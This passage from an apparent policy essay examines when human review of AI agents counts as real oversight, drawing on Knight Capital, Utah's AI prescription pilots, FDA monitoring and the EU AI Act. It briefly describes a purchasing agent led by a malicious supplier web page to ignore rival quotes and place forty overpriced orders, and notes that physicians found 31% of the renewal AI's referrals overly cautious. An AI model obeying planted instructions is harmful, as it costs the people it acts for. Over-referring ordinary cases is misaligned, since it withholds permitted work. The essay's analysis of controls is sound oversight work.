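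Darapaneni and colleagues have a related model in which unreviewed errors make later actions worse. When the harm from an unreviewed action starts at 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest mix under their illustrative figures leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If a review costs $2, that mix costs about $1.46 per action, only slightly less than the $1.50 for no review. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, which the experiments contradict, and nobody has measured how quickly errors spread in real deployments. It is still a useful reminder that *L* should include the thirty-nine orders that follow the first bad one.

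### Approving a whole plan

People tend to engage more with plans, so one approval at the start can be worth more than 40 hurried ones. But the owner can't tell from a plan what will go wrong when the agent carries it out. If each of 40 steps independently has a 0.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 18%.

Now suppose that an error in deleting the old records or sending the invoices would cost $2,000, while an error in any of the other 38 steps would cost $20 to fix. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors at $2 per review, the options compare as follows:

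| What the owner reviews after approving the plan | Expected loss avoided | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The two serious steps | $12.00 | $4 |
| All 40 steps | $14.28 | $80 |

Approving the plan and then confirming the two serious steps is clearly the best of these options, even without counting the fatigue that forty requests would cause.

In law, approving a plan can't count as approving everything that follows. Italy's data protection authority rejected a similar argument from Foodinho, a food delivery company whose employees had manually configured its system for managing riders. According to Mike, the authority held that the later decisions were still solely automated, despite human involvement at the design stage, because nobody looked at individual cases.

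However, a plan may be much more specific than a set of parameters. An owner who approves the step "send the attached invoice to these 5,000 addresses on Friday" has in substance approved that action. If the step is "resolve any conflicting records", the owner has only given the agent a mandate, because the agent will decide later what to do. The approval should cover the first kind of step but not the second.

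### A line for review and a scale for effects

None of the five tests works for all four agents alone, but a combination can if each test is used for a different purpose. An action should count as reviewed only if a person approved it or a plan that fixed its content, and that person could have checked the basis for the action in the time they actually had. Every other action with an effect in the world should count as executed by the AI. The severity and reversibility of the effect should then determine how strict the controls are.

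Under this rule, the coding agent is executing, even though the engineer presses a button to approve its changes. The shop could make the agent's role advisory by giving the engineer smaller changes or an hour to read them. The purchasing agent is also executing, but its controls can be light if the limit applies to its total spending as well as to each order. The email agent is advising, because the owner reads every draft and has time to change it. The migration agent is executing when it merges conflicting records, and it should stop for confirmation before it deletes the old ones. An insulin pump would not have to stop before every dose, because its tight limits can replace confirmation.

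Reviewers' reliance on an output has a smaller role, as evidence. A developer can't predict reviewers' habits, so those habits shouldn't determine whether it needed permission to sell the product. But a deployer that wants credit for human review should have to prove that the review happened, which Uber couldn't do. SCHUFA's situation justifies going further, because the agency was the only party that could explain the score to the person it affected.

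The test needs a dividing line because some legal questions have only two answers, even though review comes in degrees and a pure scale would describe it more accurately. A firm either needs a licence to manage investments or it doesn't, and a patient has to know whom to sue. Testing and record-keeping requirements can increase gradually with the possible harm. FDA's proposed grid for medical AI also separates activity from consequence, although it grades both.

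Firms could fairly object that this rule is less predictable than an approval test, because nobody can say exactly how many minutes a reviewer needs for a 600-line change. They can reduce the uncertainty by planting errors before launch and measuring how many their reviewers catch. Firms might also drop weak reviews that no longer bring any legal benefit. That would often be an improvement for low-stakes actions, since a review that catches almost nothing isn't worth the time it takes. For serious actions, firms would still need an effective review or an equivalent control.

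## What replaces approval of each action

Firms that stop approving each action can still control an agent. They can set limits in advance to block certain actions, monitor the agent and stop it partway through a task, or check past actions to improve later ones. Only limits reliably stop the first mistake, so they matter most when a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

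Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, US brokers must run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange, including orders that no person at the firm has read. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade on exchanges under the broker's name without checking their orders first.

The broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and block any order that would exceed it. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't switch them off. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

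These checks apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order, but they are too broad to catch every error. The rebalancing agent that misread 68% as 86% sold $26,000 of shares, which would look normal to most brokers. A limit designed for that account would work better. For example, limiting the agent's sales to 10% of the $100,000 portfolio per day would block that sale but allow the correct $8,000 one. An agent that manages a thousand accounts also needs a limit on its total sales across them.

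The limit should be in the broker's or bank's software, not just in the agent's instructions. A model may misread an instruction or follow one on a malicious web page, as the purchasing agent did, but it can't spend money if the payment system blocks the transaction. That is an advantage over a human portfolio manager's written mandate, which only works if the manager follows it. Nannini and colleagues also identify restricting an agent's privileges outside the model as a specific challenge for developers under EU law.

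### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, even though the market access rule was already in force. An incomplete software update led to the loss, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's software split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, so the function would keep sending orders if activated. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with that flag reached that server on August 1, Power Peg started and kept sending orders.

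The server turned 212 incoming orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Knight lacked several basic controls. It had no check that compared the orders leaving the server with those coming in. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. If it had, Knight could hardly have lost $460 million. Knight also had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

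Monitoring failed as well. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. As losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Its software was ordinary code, so the case is weak evidence of how AI agents fail. But an automatic limit on total positions would have worked without anyone predicting the fault, which makes such limits especially useful for agents whose faults are hard to predict.

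### Utah's two prescription pilots

Releasing an agent in stages is one way to find out whether its ordinary decisions are good, which limits can't establish. A person approves every action at first and checks less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

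The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A patient photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health problems. The AI then decides whether to renew the prescription or refer the case to a physician. The second began in October with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments based on photographs of a patient's face. The renewal stages below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the acne stages from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

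| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne treatments (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | 30, 60 or 90 more days of a drug the patient already takes | A first prescription for a treatment applied to the skin |
| Physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

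In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser described the second stage slightly differently, as covering about the next 500 patients, which would end it nearer the 600th patient.

The acne pilot removes approval sooner, although its AI starts new treatments instead of continuing old ones. That seems reasonable because the possible harm is smaller. A badly chosen acne cream will usually irritate the skin at worst, while renewing apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, could be fatal for a patient who has developed a bleeding problem.

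### What the renewal pilot has found

Utah has published results from the first five months of the renewal pilot, when physicians were still reviewing every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

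Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This measure is generous because only renewals that the first physician rejected were reviewed again, so the second review could only raise the acceptance rate. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

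An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

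Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which the AI advised physicians. Its results therefore can't show what happens once prescriptions go out without approval.

That next step worries many physicians. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the state had not consulted the board and that every refill needs clinical reassessment. The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a fair reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't justify moving to the second. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

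The American College of Physicians (2026) objects more specifically that agreement with physicians doesn't show that the AI is safe to use alone. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. This concern is serious because physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could expose some of these errors.

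### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians review the first 100 acne prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the AI may have been lucky. If it makes errors at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

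(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, provided the rate is small. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, because an AI with a 3% error rate would complete 100 cases without an error only about 5% of the time. After 500 clean cases it is 0.6%. One error in those 500 cases would raise it to just under 1%.

This calculation assumes the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, the bound becomes approximately 3/(*n* × *d*). The table applies this to the points at which the two pilots reduce their checks.

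| Cases without a detected error | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (acne, end of approval) | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| 250 (renewals, end of approval) | 1.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 500 (acne, end of full review) | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,250 (renewals, end of full review) | 0.24% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

So 500 clean cases with weak reviewers are no stronger evidence than 100 with perfect ones. The state could estimate *d* by planting errors, and without that estimate it can't interpret a clean record.

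The cases also have to be independent, and later patients have to resemble earlier ones. Doctronic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than three for different patients, because the AI may have the same wrong information about that patient each time. If the company changes its model, the old cases are evidence about the old version, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

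The renewal pilot's record isn't clean in this sense, since physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. Whether those recommendations were errors depends on what the missing information would have shown.

The share of renewals reviewed in later stages also matters. Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes that stage as a 10% sample. With one renewal per patient, finding no errors in a 10% sample would put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate for that stage, compared with 0.3% if physicians reviewed every renewal and found none.

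For acne creams, a bound of 0.6% may be good enough. For an error that could kill, a regulator might want to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases without such an error, more than a pilot of this size can provide. Tests on stored cases can help, and Nolla says it ran more than 10,000 before launch, but they can't show how real patients will answer questions or photograph themselves.

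### Monitoring after release

Medical AI sold nationally raises the same problem on a larger scale. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before release if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual or sudden changes in performance, known as drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

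Repeated testing is best at detecting changes in the model itself. Suppose a device answered 950 of 1,000 stored test cases correctly before release, and its developer runs the same test every night. A score of 945 could easily be chance, but a fall to 900 would suggest that something has changed, perhaps because the underlying model's supplier updated it without notice. Innolitics proposed a nightly test to catch such changes in 2024.

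Stored tests don't catch changes outside the device. If a laboratory starts reporting kidney results in different units, the dosing agent might misread every new result while still passing the nightly test, because the stored cases use the old units. A separate check could catch this by raising an alarm when the agent halves far fewer doses than it did the month before.

Sampled review can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it is slow. Suppose an AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 20 of them wrong. If physicians review 5% of the renewals, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and if they review 10%, about an 88% chance. They still have to recognise the error, and by then many of the patients will have taken the drug.

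Innolitics strongly supports the FDA's proposed trade. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a device and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the device. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its point about versions is good, because a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about the model that replaced it.

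Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will make the trade. Existing quality rules require developers to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative model's performance may drift without any deliberate change. The FDA has previously suggested that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the earlier evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

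Another objection is that the trade moves risk from developers to the first patients. By the 3/*n* calculation, a study of 100 cases with no errors is compatible with up to about 300 errors among the first 10,000 patients, and an error-free study of 500 cases with up to about 60. Monitoring would reduce these errors only if it caught the problem early. The FDA could limit the risk by restricting how many patients may use the device at first.

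The trade also depends on how quickly errors become visible. If an app gives bad advice on treating poison ivy, the patient will probably notice within days. A false all-clear from the eye test IDx-DR can go unnoticed for a year or more. Monitoring such a device would have to include re-examining some of the patients it cleared, because waiting for complaints would miss these errors.

### Human oversight in the EU

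Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would rule out a manager who has been told never to interrupt the system.

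Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as border control.

The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

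A stop button is of limited use for an agent. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop their system because they didn't understand what was wrong. Stopping can also leave a task half finished. If the migration agent halts after deleting a firm's old customer records but before checking the new ones, the firm may have no usable records. The developer needs to decide in advance where a task can safely stop.

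A more basic limitation of the power to reverse an output is that some actions are irreversible. A reviewer who finds the dosing agent's overdose the next morning can prevent another, and the hospital can compensate the patient, but neither can restore the patient's hearing. Reviewing an action afterwards is enough only if someone can still undo it.

A later review can replace approval if there is enough delay to stop the action before it causes harm. If a physician reviews a renewal an hour after the AI sends it, and the patient doesn't collect the drug until that evening, the physician can still cancel it. A review at the end of the month would be too late. When an agent can't wait, tight limits on what it can do can replace approval, as they do for an insulin pump. If neither a delay nor a tight limit is possible, a person should approve the action.

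### Records of delegated authority

When these controls fail, someone has to work out who was responsible. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Doctronic's agreement provides for a log of every decision point. But a log of what the agent did isn't enough, because it doesn't show what anyone had allowed it to do.

Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They also propose a chain of records linking the original data to the final effect, with a new entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The purchasing agent that placed forty overpriced orders shows what such records might contain.

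| What to record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted authority | The factory manager, on March 3, for six months | Whether the agent had permission to act for the factory |
| The limits | 50,000 rupees per order, with no monthly total | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or the limits were too loose |
| The version in use | The model, instructions and tools on the day of each order | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
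| What the agent read | The web page telling it to ignore a rival's quotes | Whether the developer should have guarded against the attack |
| What it did | Forty orders, with times, prices and confirmations | The size of the loss and when someone could have stopped it |
| Who checked, and when | A monthly review by the finance office | Whether a reasonable reviewer would have found the problem sooner |

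Because the agent stayed within its limits, the factory is partly responsible for not setting a monthly limit. The developer may also be responsible if it sold an agent that follows instructions it finds on suppliers' web pages. If the records had shown a monthly limit that the payment system failed to enforce, much of the blame would shift to whoever ran that system.

The names in a record have to be accurate. Under Doctronic's agreement, Utah won't discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI authorised, even if that physician never dealt with the patient. Someone who saw only the name could easily think the physician made the decision. The agreement reduces this risk by requiring Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals come from an AI.

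Utah's two agreements also address liability after the records identify a company. Both make the company fully responsible for monitoring its service and preserve patients' legal remedies. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, who also co-wrote the review of AI liability cases, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. The later contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds that Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Robinhood's customers have no comparable protection when an agent loses their money.

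The most reliable records come from systems that the agent can't edit, such as a pharmacy's list of prescriptions or a broker's order log. An agent's own explanation of its reasons is weaker evidence. The records also have to last as long as people can bring claims. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but an injured patient may have years to bring a claim.
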